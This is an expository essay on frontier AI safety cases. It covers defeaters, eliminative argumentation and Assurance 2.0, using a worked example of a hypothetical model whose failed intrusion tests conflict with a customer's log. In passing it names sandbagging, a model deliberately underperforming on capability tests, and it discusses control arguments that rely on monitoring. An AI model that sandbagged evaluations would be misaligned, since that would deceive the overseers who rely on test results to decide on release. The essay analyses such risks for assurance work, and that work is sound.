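# Conflicting evidence and unrebutted defeaters in AI safety cases

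## What a safety case claims and how evidence can count against it

A safety case sets out the reasons and the evidence for believing that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have written them for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers and decision-makers then judge whether the argument holds.

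Evidence about AI systems can conflict. A model may fail every test for a dangerous skill, and a few weeks later a user may report that the same model has used that skill on a real network. The developer then has to decide how much the report should lower its confidence that the model is safe, and whether an unresolved doubt is reason enough to withhold the model.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

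Writers on AI mostly borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its Defence Standard 00-56, which AISI quotes, defines one as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four parts: objectives, scope, evidence and arguments. The objectives are what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. In one of the paper's sketches, the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope is the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The evidence consists of test results, outside reviews and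 forecasts, and the arguments connect it to the objectives.

The arguments form a tree. The top claim is the conclusion that the developer wants to establish, and the narrower claims below it should together imply it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree whose top claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two claims supporting it are that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

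A safety case needs an argument as well as good test results. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must explain why the results mean the system is safe, and that reviewers should presume it unsafe until someone convinces them otherwise. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a claim from the confidence it deserves, using the example of a weather forecaster who claims, "It will be sunny tomorrow." If the forecaster has been wrong in one in twenty such forecasts, a listener should hold the claim with 95% confidence. Most of the difficulty with conflicting evidence is in deciding that level of confidence.

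*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Elsewhere, assurance had long meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rule-following gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Frontier AI has no such rules. Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers have to work out for themselves how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk, whereas car electronics and aircraft software have standards that set this.

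AISI took up safety cases in 2024 for related reasons. Developers approached safety differently, so an argument fitted to each system made more sense than a single checklist. AISI also judged that models at the time were too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore enough. Stronger models might need other arguments, and AISI wanted to sketch these well before anyone had to rely on them.

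The companies have moved at different speeds. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it would make a model with critical capabilities generally available only after a governance body had approved the safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still requires a safety case for such models and allows for revisions after incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation would be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had already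 introduced.

Some safety engineers think that the AI field uses the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to start the case when the model is finished, look for problems, find none, and offer this as the reason to release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are a small part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the value of safety cases in any industry, though most practitioners believe in them. Where evidence conflicts, the complaint about timing seems more serious than this lack of empirical support. If a case rests mainly on a search that found nothing, one credible finding removes most of its support.

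### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might offer into four kinds, and a lot of later work on AI safety cases uses its terms.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer relies on measures such as monitoring to stop a system that might be dangerous if left alone. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could do great harm but will not, because it robustly behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the system to be safe and are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

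Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful. The reason, according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), is that inability and control arguments both require the system's capabilities to be below some threshold, so neither will hold once systems are advanced enough.

Clymer and colleagues list six conditions that must hold for an inability argument to work. First, a red team, people whose job is to attack the system, has worked out how someone could use it to cause the harm. Second, the team has designed test tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could pass. Third, the system fails the tasks even after extra training meant to make it succeed. Fourth, that training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. Fifth, the system stays incapable for as long as it is in use. Sixth, the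 red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

The failed tests are one of the six items. The fourth item concerns elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance, and the case can fail on that item even if every test result stands as reported. AISI likewise argues that when any search for danger finds nothing, people can trust the result only if there is a separate, positive argument that the searchers were capable and had good reason to look hard.

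### Three ways to attack an argument

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The idea comes from the philosopher John Pollock's work on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein brought it into engineering in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), as part of what became eliminative argumentation, a method that measures confidence by the doubts a developer has eliminated. They recognise only three types of defeater, which they explain using an example about a bird.

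Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The argument has a conclusion (Tweety can fly), a piece of evidence (Tweety is a bird) and a rule linking them (if something is a bird, it can fly). A critic can attack any of the three.

The argument that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird can face three kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater attacks the conclusion, for example with evidence that Tweety is a penguin, since penguins do not fly. An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence, as when Tweety turns out to be a bat and not a bird. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to conclusion. If Tweety belongs to a species of bird that flies but is still a juvenile, the rule that birds fly is not safe to apply.

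Only learning that Tweety is a penguin gives a reason to think that Tweety cannot fly. A juvenile may or may not have learned yet. A bat can fly, so the conclusion is true even though the evidence for it was false. Undermining and undercutting defeaters remove the support for a claim without showing that the claim is wrong. Reviewers of a safety case still have to consider both kinds, because the developer has the burden of proof and a safety claim that has lost its support is no longer established, even if it is true.

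The same distinctions apply when a developer argues that a model cannot do something dangerous because it failed all the tests. A verified instance of the model doing it would be a rebutting defeater. Evidence that testers had used an older version of the model, or that a faulty script had scored successes as failures, would be an undermining defeater. An undercutting defeater would be a reason to doubt that the results, even if accurate, show that the model lacks the capability. For example, the elicitation may have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test.

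Researchers disagree about who should look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Clymer and colleagues would go further and have reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases.

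### How much a piece of evidence weighs

A doubt's size has to be measured separately from its type. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Take a garage that sees 1,000 cars, of which 100 have worn brakes. Suppose that 60% of the cars with worn brakes make a grinding noise, and that 12% of the cars with sound brakes make it too, for some harmless reason. For the claim "these brakes are worn", the noise then has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 12%, which is 5. To use the ratio, a mechanic states the starting chance as odds and multiplies:

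odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before anyone listens to a car, the odds that it has worn brakes are 1 to 9 (100 cars against 900). If it makes the noise, the odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Counting cars gives the same answer, because 60 cars with worn brakes and 108 cars with good brakes make the noise, and 60 out of 168 is about 36%.

Silence is also evidence. It occurs in 40% of the cars with worn brakes and 88% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.45. This lowers the chance of worn brakes from 10% to about 5%. Silence can't lower the chance much further, because so many worn brakes are silent.

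Counter-evidence is evidence that is more likely if a claim is false than if it is true. For example, a grinding noise is fairly strong counter-evidence to the claim "these brakes are sound", yet most cars that make the noise have sound brakes. Counter-evidence can deserve a lot of attention and still leave the claim more likely than not.

A second piece of evidence justifies a second multiplication only if it adds new information. Ten recordings of the same noise from the same car provide little more evidence than one.

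### Model M and the customer's log

A hypothetical developer wants to offer a model, M, to paying customers. The danger is network intrusion, which means breaking into someone else's computer network. The developer's top claim is that releasing M does not create an unacceptable risk of harm from one stated class of intrusion. It offers two separate lines of argument, called legs, for this claim.

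The inability leg is the claim that M cannot complete an intrusion of this class without human help. The evidence is that M never succeeded in a suite of 300 evaluation attempts. The safeguards leg is a control argument that a set of safeguards should stop the harm even if M is capable of such an intrusion.

Then a customer sends in a log that appears to show M completing an intrusion of this class without human help. The log is a field report, meaning evidence from real use rather than from a planned measurement. Nobody has yet confirmed that it is what it appears to be.

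The numbers for the example are invented and purely illustrative.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that M is capable, before any of the evidence | 20% |
| Chance that the suite misses the capability in all 300 attempts, if M is capable | 10% |
| How much likelier the customer's report is if M is capable than if it is not | 10 times |
| Chance that the safeguards fail to stop the harm, if M is capable | 5% |

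Real developers seldom have figures this clean. Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a cyber inability case and found it hard to put any credible numbers on confidence.

If M is not capable, all 300 attempts are certain to fail. The 10% in the table is the chance that the whole suite misses a capability that M has. Running more attempts does not reduce that chance, because the attempts share their prompts, tools and test environment, and a setup that is wrong for M affects all of them.

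If the log is genuine, it is a rebutting defeater for the inability leg. But the log is also open to defeaters. Someone may have altered it, or a person may have done the hard steps without the log showing it. For now, the doubt the log raises is an open defeater, because nobody has refuted it, removed it by changing M or the safety case, or accepted it as a residual risk, which would mean judging it tolerable and recording the reasons.

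A defender of the release could argue that 300 failures outweigh one unconfirmed log. A critic could answer that a single success is enough to refute the word "cannot". Neither argument accounts for the safeguards, which might keep the top claim true even if M is capable. The developer still has to work out how probable it should consider it, given the tests, the log and the safeguards, that M is capable and the safeguards fail. It also has to decide whether the open doubt about the inability leg blocks the release until someone resolves it.

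## How eliminative argumentation measures confidence by eliminated doubts

The developer of Model M has 300 failed intrusion attempts and one worrying log, and needs to record how each bears on the claim that M cannot break into a network without human help. It can do this with eliminative argumentation, the method that brought the three types of defeater into engineering. The developer lists the reasons to doubt the claim, rules out as many as it can, and reports its confidence as the number of doubts it has eliminated.

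### From Bacon's induction to Cohen's grades

The idea goes back to 1620, when Francis Bacon complained that people who only list positive instances reach conclusions from too few facts. Bacon thought that a general rule gains support from the range of circumstances in which it holds, and that a single counter-example disproves it. Graydon (2016) traces the idea from Bacon to modern safety engineering in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*.

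In the twentieth century the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this into a system for grading hypotheses, called eliminative induction. One of his examples is Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a source of sugar on blue cardboard and tested whether bees would return to it. Bees that returned might have been following the smell or shape of the food source, so he varied those too. Each variation that doesn't change the result eliminates a rival explanation. Repeating the first trial a hundred times might expose a mistake in it, but wouldn't eliminate any rival explanations.

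Cohen wrote the grade of a hypothesis as i|n, read as "i out of n", where n is the number of tests in a series and i is the last one the hypothesis passed. He required the tests to run in order of importance, starting with the variable most likely to falsify a hypothesis of that kind, and each test to include all the earlier ones. A hypothesis graded 4|n has therefore survived everything that one graded 3|n has survived, and more.

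Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, kept the notation and replaced Cohen's tests with defeaters. If a developer has identified n defeaters for a claim and shown i of them to be false, its confidence in the claim is i|n. They call this a Baconian probability. A value of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false, as an ordinary probability of zero would.

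In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues call a passed test "meaningless" until someone explains which doubt it removes. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt about a system's failure rate, another 15,000 add nothing to Baconian confidence. M's 300 failures remove only the doubt about whether M would succeed at these tasks with these prompts and tools.

### The keypad example

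The 2013 paper illustrates the method with an imaginary medical device whose users type in settings on a keypad. One claim in its safety case is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence for this claim is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

Goodenough and colleagues draw a confidence map, a diagram that shows the claims, the evidence, the rules that link them, and the doubts about each.

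The argument begins with the claim and two rebutting defeaters. Experts who examine the design might find an ambiguous marking, or users might misread the markings and make errors. The design review addresses the first defeater, and the logs address the second.

The next step is to check the answers themselves for undermining defeaters of the evidence and undercutting defeaters of the inferences. This gives six more specific doubts, which are at the ends, or leaves, of the map.

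| Evidence | Doubt at the leaf | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review found no ambiguities | The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | There were too few trials to meet every situation that exposes an ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
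| Logs show no user errors | The users were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
| Logs show no user errors | The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

The map contains eight defeaters, but only the six at the leaves count towards the score, because they replace the two broad ones above them. The developer has eliminated four of the six, so its confidence that the markings are unambiguous is 4|6.

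The score shows how far the developer has got through its list of doubts. It doesn't estimate how often keypads have ambiguous markings, so it doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that the markings are unambiguous. Simplifying the score to 2|3 would also be wrong, because that would mean one doubt is still open when there are two.

The developer dismisses the doubt about the review process because the reviewers followed accepted practice for this kind of review, but a stubborn critic could ask how anyone knows that they did. Goodenough and colleagues stop refining when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. Their fuller 2015 report, which Graydon quotes, uses a separate mark for places where the writer stopped because "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". A reviewer can then see where the writer stopped and challenge that decision.

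### Why the remaining doubts matter more than the total

Goodenough and colleagues say the second number in 4|6 is not very interesting. They care about the two open doubts, because those are the reasons confidence is incomplete and they show the developer where more work might be worthwhile.

Their 2012 report shows that the total depends on how someone sets out the argument, which is a good reason to play it down. The example is a small program with four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one so bad that every run of the block fails. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully. If the developer lists one doubt for each block, confidence is 3|4. But the program has only two routes through it, and the test has covered one of them, so listing one doubt for each route gives 1|2. One doubt remains in both cases. Goodenough and colleagues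 conclude that nobody should compare the scores of two different arguments.

They use the same program to contrast their measure with ordinary probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the chance that the whole program is free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, before the test. After the test, only one block is in question, and the chance rises only to 99.9%, while Baconian confidence rises from 0|4 to 3|4. They think the Baconian measure gives more insight into why the test should increase confidence.

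The Baconian score does describe the test's contribution better, but it leaves out that the program was 99.6% likely to be fine before the test. A person who has to decide whether to use the program would surely want to know that. The paper accepts that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe, so it puts the probability into the claim. For example, the developer claims that the system is safe with 99.99% probability, and then lists and eliminates doubts about that claim.

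### Objections to counting doubts

The most obvious problem with counting doubts is that some matter far more than others. Graydon gives the example of a claim about software that rests on test results. One doubt is that the testers used the wrong version of the software. Another is that random bit flips in a computer's memory corrupted the test report while someone was typing it up. The second is extremely unlikely, though nobody can rule it out completely, and it adds as much to the count as the first.

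Model M shows a serious problem with counting doubts without weighing them. Suppose the developer has listed four doubts about the 300 failures: the testers had the wrong version of M, the scoring script was faulty, the elicitation was weak, and M was sandbagging. It has eliminated the first two, so its confidence is 2|4 (these counts, like the other numbers in the example, are illustrative). The customer's log now adds a fifth doubt, and confidence falls to 2|5. Graydon's bit flips would have had the same effect, because the count ignores the log's likelihood ratio of 10.

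If investigators then confirm that the log is genuine, the score is still 2|5, because a doubt that nobody has investigated and a doubt that has proved correct both count as "not eliminated". But a genuine log would show that the claim is false, regardless of the other four doubts.

Goodenough and colleagues have given two replies to the problem of unequal doubts. In 2012 they conceded that the numbers "really should account for relative defeater likelihood or importance" and left this for a later report. By 2013, in a workshop paper that Graydon quotes, they had decided that weighting doubts was not essential. They argued that a sensible developer would not pad a safety case with trivial doubts, just as they would not pad it with wildly improbable hazards to take credit for eliminating them.

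Leaving out trivial doubts deals reasonably well with the bit flips but not with the log, because it only sets a minimum importance for the doubts that remain, and a decisive counter-example can still be far above that minimum. The method handles the log through a separate rule in the 2012 report for defeaters that nobody can eliminate. If a system sometimes fails at low temperatures, the developer can no longer claim that it works reliably. It has to fix the system or narrow the claim, for example by telling users not to operate it below freezing. A confirmed log would likewise require M's developer to change M or give up the claim, regardless of the score.

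Graydon also points out that Cohen considered and rejected counting passed tests, partly because some variables are much better than others at exposing false hypotheses. For example, whether birds are mating may matter more to a hypothesis about their plumage than the temperature does. Cohen's grades avoid this problem because his tests have a fixed order and each includes the ones before it. Eliminative argumentation drops both conditions but still treats 2|3 as more support than 1|3. Given one serious doubt and two minor ones, a developer who eliminates only the minor ones reaches 2|3, while a developer who eliminates only the serious one gets 1|3 but may well have the safer system.

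A related objection is that a developer who lists fewer doubts gets a better score. If the keypad's designers had never thought of atypical users or conditions, they would have scored a perfect 4|4. Concentrating on the remaining doubts does not help, because these include only doubts that someone has written down. Graydon says that Goodenough and colleagues assume developers will not choose their doubts to mislead. He answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the example of the blocks and routes shows.

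The map for the keypad as a whole includes the doubt that the designers may not have identified every relevant design error, and reviewers are expected to propose further defeaters. This at least makes the completeness of the list an explicit question, which is better than assuming good faith. Answering it requires a separate argument about the people who searched, as AISI wants whenever a search finds nothing.

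The third complaint is that doubts never run out, since every answer invites another question. Goodenough and colleagues admit this, and say that most people find it disturbing when they first meet the method. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that engineers always have to decide when they have dealt with enough doubts. Their method only makes that decision visible. This is a fair reply, since no other method of arguing for safety avoids the problem, but it means that a full score such as 6|6 depends on someone's judgement about when to stop. A developer in a hurry to release a model may dismiss further doubts as "unproductive" too early.

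Nobody seems to have tested whether the scores help people make better decisions. In 2016, Graydon knew of no published study that showed a benefit or compared it with the harm of misleading numbers, and he recommended that researchers rename the measure to avoid confusion with Cohen's. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve other proposals for calculating confidence, most of which used networks of conditional probabilities or formal theories of belief. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and for nine of the twelve they found cases in which the calculation gave an implausible answer. The weakness of the Baconian count is therefore a poor reason to switch to one of these methods.

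The confidence map is easier to defend than the score because Graydon's criticisms concern the arithmetic. A reviewer can read the list of open doubts and judge how serious each one is without adding them up.

### Evidence that lowers confidence

A safety case describes what the developer knows at a particular time, and later evidence may make the case look worse. In the 2012 report, when a defeater stands, the developer can only fix the system or change the claim. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists more ways to respond to counter-evidence.

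The first group of responses removes the counter-evidence. The developer can fix the system, restrict the claim, or show that the reported error was not an error. For M, this could mean retraining the model, limiting the claim to customers who have no access to certain tools, or proving that a person did the hard steps in the log.

The other responses accept the counter-evidence and the lower confidence that comes with it. The developer can add a new defeater to the argument or "uneliminate" an old one. If M's developer had eliminated the doubt about weak elicitation, a credible log would be a reason to restore it, because a customer may have found a way of using M that the testers missed. The developer may also leave the argument unchanged if the counter-evidence merely fits a doubt that was already open. This is legitimate, but a developer with a vague enough open doubt could assign almost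 any counter-evidence to it and change nothing.

Safety engineers Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce later worked with Goodenough and Weinstock on incremental assurance, a more systematic way to add evidence over time, described in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023). The developer writes down in the safety case how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify, including evidence it does not have yet. It rates that confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high and gives a reason for each rating.

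In one example, the doubt is that a routine for sorting data contains a defect. If engineers have inspected the code and the routine has passed its tests, confidence that it is free of defects is moderate, because inspection and testing cannot prove that no defect exists. A formal mathematical proof would raise confidence to high. Until someone produces that proof, the case marks it as unavailable and confidence stays at moderate.

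A longer example draws on experience with an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada developed. Controllers assign each aircraft an identifying code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The developer claims that the software detects duplicates in time, and part of its evidence comes from simulations. A reviewer might doubt that the simulations covered enough operating conditions. The simulations were based on real operations, which gives only low confidence that they did. An analysis showing that they covered the known hazardous scenarios would give high confidence, but in the example that analysis is missing. The low rating carries up through the argument, so the developer cannot claim high confidence that it has dealt with duplicate codes on incoming aircraft.

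The same structure can also include counter-evidence. Diemert and colleagues mention reports of misbehaviour from field trials, which a developer would enter as evidence along with a rule for how much they reduce confidence. M's developer could have written in advance that 300 failures and an outside check of the elicitation justify moderate confidence in M's inability. The developer could have added that a credible report of a real intrusion reduces this confidence to low until someone explains the report. The developer would then find it harder to decide, with a release date approaching, that the log doesn't matter much.

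This approach no longer gives all doubts equal weight, and its authors include two of the three people who devised the original count. The drawback is that everything now depends on engineering judgement about which level each combination deserves. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge this and say that formally combining different degrees of confidence needs further research. They also reject the demand that no doubt should remain, because real systems almost always have some that nobody can resolve.

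Industry has produced a little evidence about what the method is like to use. BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, using a standard diagram notation and networks of conditional probabilities. All six satisfied the auditors who issued its safety certificates. For the 2018 certification of the same product, the company switched to eliminative induction. It reports that the method still does not produce a number, but lets people question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. It adds that this may make an inadequate product harder to certify, and that the resulting case appears more honest. This is one company's opinion of its own work, and it does not establish that the operating system became safer. Still, QNX had little obvious reason to look for new doubts about a product that had already passed its audits.

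## What one open doubt does to the conclusion in Assurance 2.0

Eliminative argumentation lets a developer report a score while some doubts are still open. Assurance 2.0, which Barrett and colleagues tried out on a cyber inability case, is stricter. If anyone attaches a doubt to a claim that the conclusion depends on, the conclusion has no support until someone deals with the doubt. In Model M's case, the conclusion would lose its support as soon as someone entered the customer's log, even before anyone had checked whether the log was genuine.

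The framework comes from Robin Bloomfield, of the British safety firm Adelard, and John Rushby, of SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they observed that many people see safety cases as slowing innovation, and proposed to fix this by making the cases more rigorous.

### Indefeasible justification

A finished case has to provide an indefeasible justification for its top claim. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, and introduces it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time, because she would drop that reason if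 she learned that the clock had stopped.

A justification is indefeasible if no new information would make people give it up. Nobody can check a justification against everything there is to know, so Rushby accepts a more realistic standard, which is that the people responsible cannot think of any credible information that would change their minds.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a case can be indefeasible with some doubts remaining if the developer knows about them, has examined them and has consciously decided that they do not affect the conclusion. A case fails this standard if it may contain doubts that nobody has noticed, or that somebody noticed but did not address. M's developer has noticed the log, so it cannot claim an indefeasible case without addressing the log.

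In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also use indefeasibility to decide when the work is finished. The developer can stop once it is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This still takes judgement, but it is a stricter test than stopping when new doubts seem unproductive.

The standard also requires every step of the developer's argument to be deductive, which means that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In many safety cases, the lower claims only strongly suggest the upper one. Rushby objects that this leaves a gap in the reasoning that a defeater can always fill.

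Closing the gap usually takes an extra claim, called a side-claim. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. The side-claim is that the list is complete, and the developer must support it with evidence of how the engineers looked for hazards. M's inability leg would need a side-claim that any model capable of this class of intrusion would have succeeded at least once in 300 attempts. The illustrative 10% chance that the suite misses a real capability is a doubt about this side-claim.

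Tests cover only a sample of situations. Rushby argues that they can still meet such a standard, because almost all evidence is partial and developers can manage this "graduated" weakness by testing more or adding another kind of evidence. He contrasts it with "noetic" defeat, in which something is wrong with the whole basis of the evidence. The objection that 300 attempts are too few is graduated, while the objection that a faulty script scored M's successes as failures is noetic. The developer has to eliminate the noetic objection, since such a fault would make all 300 results worthless.

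### How each claim gets its value

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give rules for working out whether each claim in a case is true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the case has not established it.

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. The first pass ignores ordinary defeaters and gives each claim a value based on what is below it. The calculation then applies the defeaters and passes any changes up the tree.

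| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| An assumption that the developer has marked and justified | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| A claim taken from a separate case | The value it has in that case, or unsupported if it has none yet |
| A claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the evidence means | True, unsupported or false, depending on the weight of the evidence |
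| Any other parent claim | True if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an exact defeater attached | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

A doubt that nobody has investigated is a defeater with nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported. It makes its target unsupported too, however much evidence the target has. A claim with an unsupported subclaim is also unsupported, so each parent claim becomes unsupported in turn, up to the conclusion at the top.

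The table has two rows for evidence because Assurance 2.0 separates what someone measured from what they want to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with Second World War bombers, where an accurate measurement could lead to the wrong conclusion. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour most. But all these planes had made it home. The statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

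For the step from measurement to conclusion, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a measure of how well the evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. Their example comes from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, so the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is positive if the evidence favours the claim, zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence favours the negation. The claim counts as true if the logarithm is strongly positive and as unsupported if it is near zero. If the logarithm is strongly negative, the evidence is counter-evidence, and the claim counts as false provided that the measurement and any side-claim are true.

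The 2020 paper has an example of neutral evidence. A developer wants to show that its method for deciding whether a test has passed is sound, and offers results from the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, these results have zero weight as evidence about the changed requirements, though they may look respectable.

With the illustrative figures for M, the 300 failures are ten times more likely if M is incapable than if it is capable, so they score +1 for the inability claim in base-10 logarithms. The customer's report is ten times more likely if M is capable, so it scores −1. If the developer weighs them together and treats them as independent, the scores cancel out and the claim is unsupported. Judging the report alone is harder, because Bloomfield and colleagues give no threshold for "strongly" negative. They don't require numbers, and accept estimates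 of the probabilities as low, medium or high. A person therefore has to decide whether a report counts as weak evidence or as counter-evidence, even though everything above it in the tree follows mechanically.

### Why a false claim does not make its parent false

An unsupported claim leaves its parent claim unsupported, but the parent may still be true even if the claim is false. Concluding that the parent must be false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, if it rained last night, the street is wet, but a night without rain does not guarantee a dry street, since someone may have washed it.

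M's developer argues that the release is acceptable if M cannot complete an intrusion and the safeguards work. Learning that M can complete an intrusion leaves the top claim unsupported, because this argument no longer establishes it. It does not show that the release is unacceptable, since the safeguards may be enough.

Bloomfield and colleagues are equally cautious about ordinary defeaters, which they also call exploratory. Even when investigation confirms such a defeater, they treat its target as unsupported rather than false. This suits an undermining defeater such as "the testers used the wrong version of M", but it seems too weak for a doubt that contradicts the claim. The software cannot tell which doubts are contradictions because people write claims in ordinary language, which it does not interpret.

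Exact defeaters solve this problem. The user marks a defeater as the exact negation of the claim it attacks, so the claim is true if the defeater is false, and false if the defeater is true. The claim may not have a supporting argument of its own, and the software ignores any that is present. Exact defeaters also allow Assurance 2.0 to accommodate eliminative argumentation. A developer can attach "the system is unsafe" to "the system is safe" as an exact defeater, then refute every reason for thinking the system unsafe.

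The 2024 report illustrates both kinds of defeater with the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. Someone argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine, and adds a side-claim that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim because parts that work now may soon fail. The reviewer would be right if any one of the three parts were about to fail.

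The developer checks the bulb and finds it is an LED, which lasts a long time. The claim "the bulb has a long life" is therefore true. It is an exact defeater of "the bulb works now but soon wears out", so that worry is false. But nobody has checked the switch or the wiring, so the worries about them are unsupported. The reviewer's doubt is therefore unsupported too, as are the side-claim and the conclusion that the light is fine.

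The conclusion still has no support because it depends on a question that nobody has answered, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the light and one of the three worries has turned out to be groundless. The report's remedy is to rewrite the case to cover future failures as well as present ones.

### How a doubt leaves the case

Bloomfield and colleagues call a case open if it has active defeaters or unfinished parts, and closed otherwise. A defeater stops being active when the developer refutes it, addresses it with a change, or accepts it as a residual risk.

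To refute a defeater, the developer has to argue that it is false. The original case then stands as if nobody had raised the doubt, though the developer can keep the exchange on file for later reviewers with the same doubt.

If the defeater turns out to be true, the developer has to change the case or the system, as in eliminative argumentation. The developer can then mark the defeater as "addressed", which turns it into a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues want the comment to include a written explanation, because an old defeater can be hard to understand once the argument it attacked has changed.

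Alternatively, the developer can accept the defeater as a residual risk, and the rules then give it the value false. An accepted defeater therefore has the same effect on the top claim as a disproved one. A decision-maker who sees only that the top claim is true has to read the list of residual risks to find out whether the developer disproved the defeater or accepted it.

### What happens to Model M's top claim

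Suppose M's developer has dealt with every doubt except the log. The inability leg and the safeguards leg must both hold, because Bloomfield and colleagues treat alternative arguments for the same claim as a conjunction.

| What happens to the log | Inability claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| It goes into the case as a doubt, and nobody has examined it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| It proves genuine, and the developer records it as an ordinary defeater | Unsupported | Unsupported |
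| It proves genuine, and the developer enters it as counter-evidence | False | Unsupported |
| It proves to be forged or misread | True | True |

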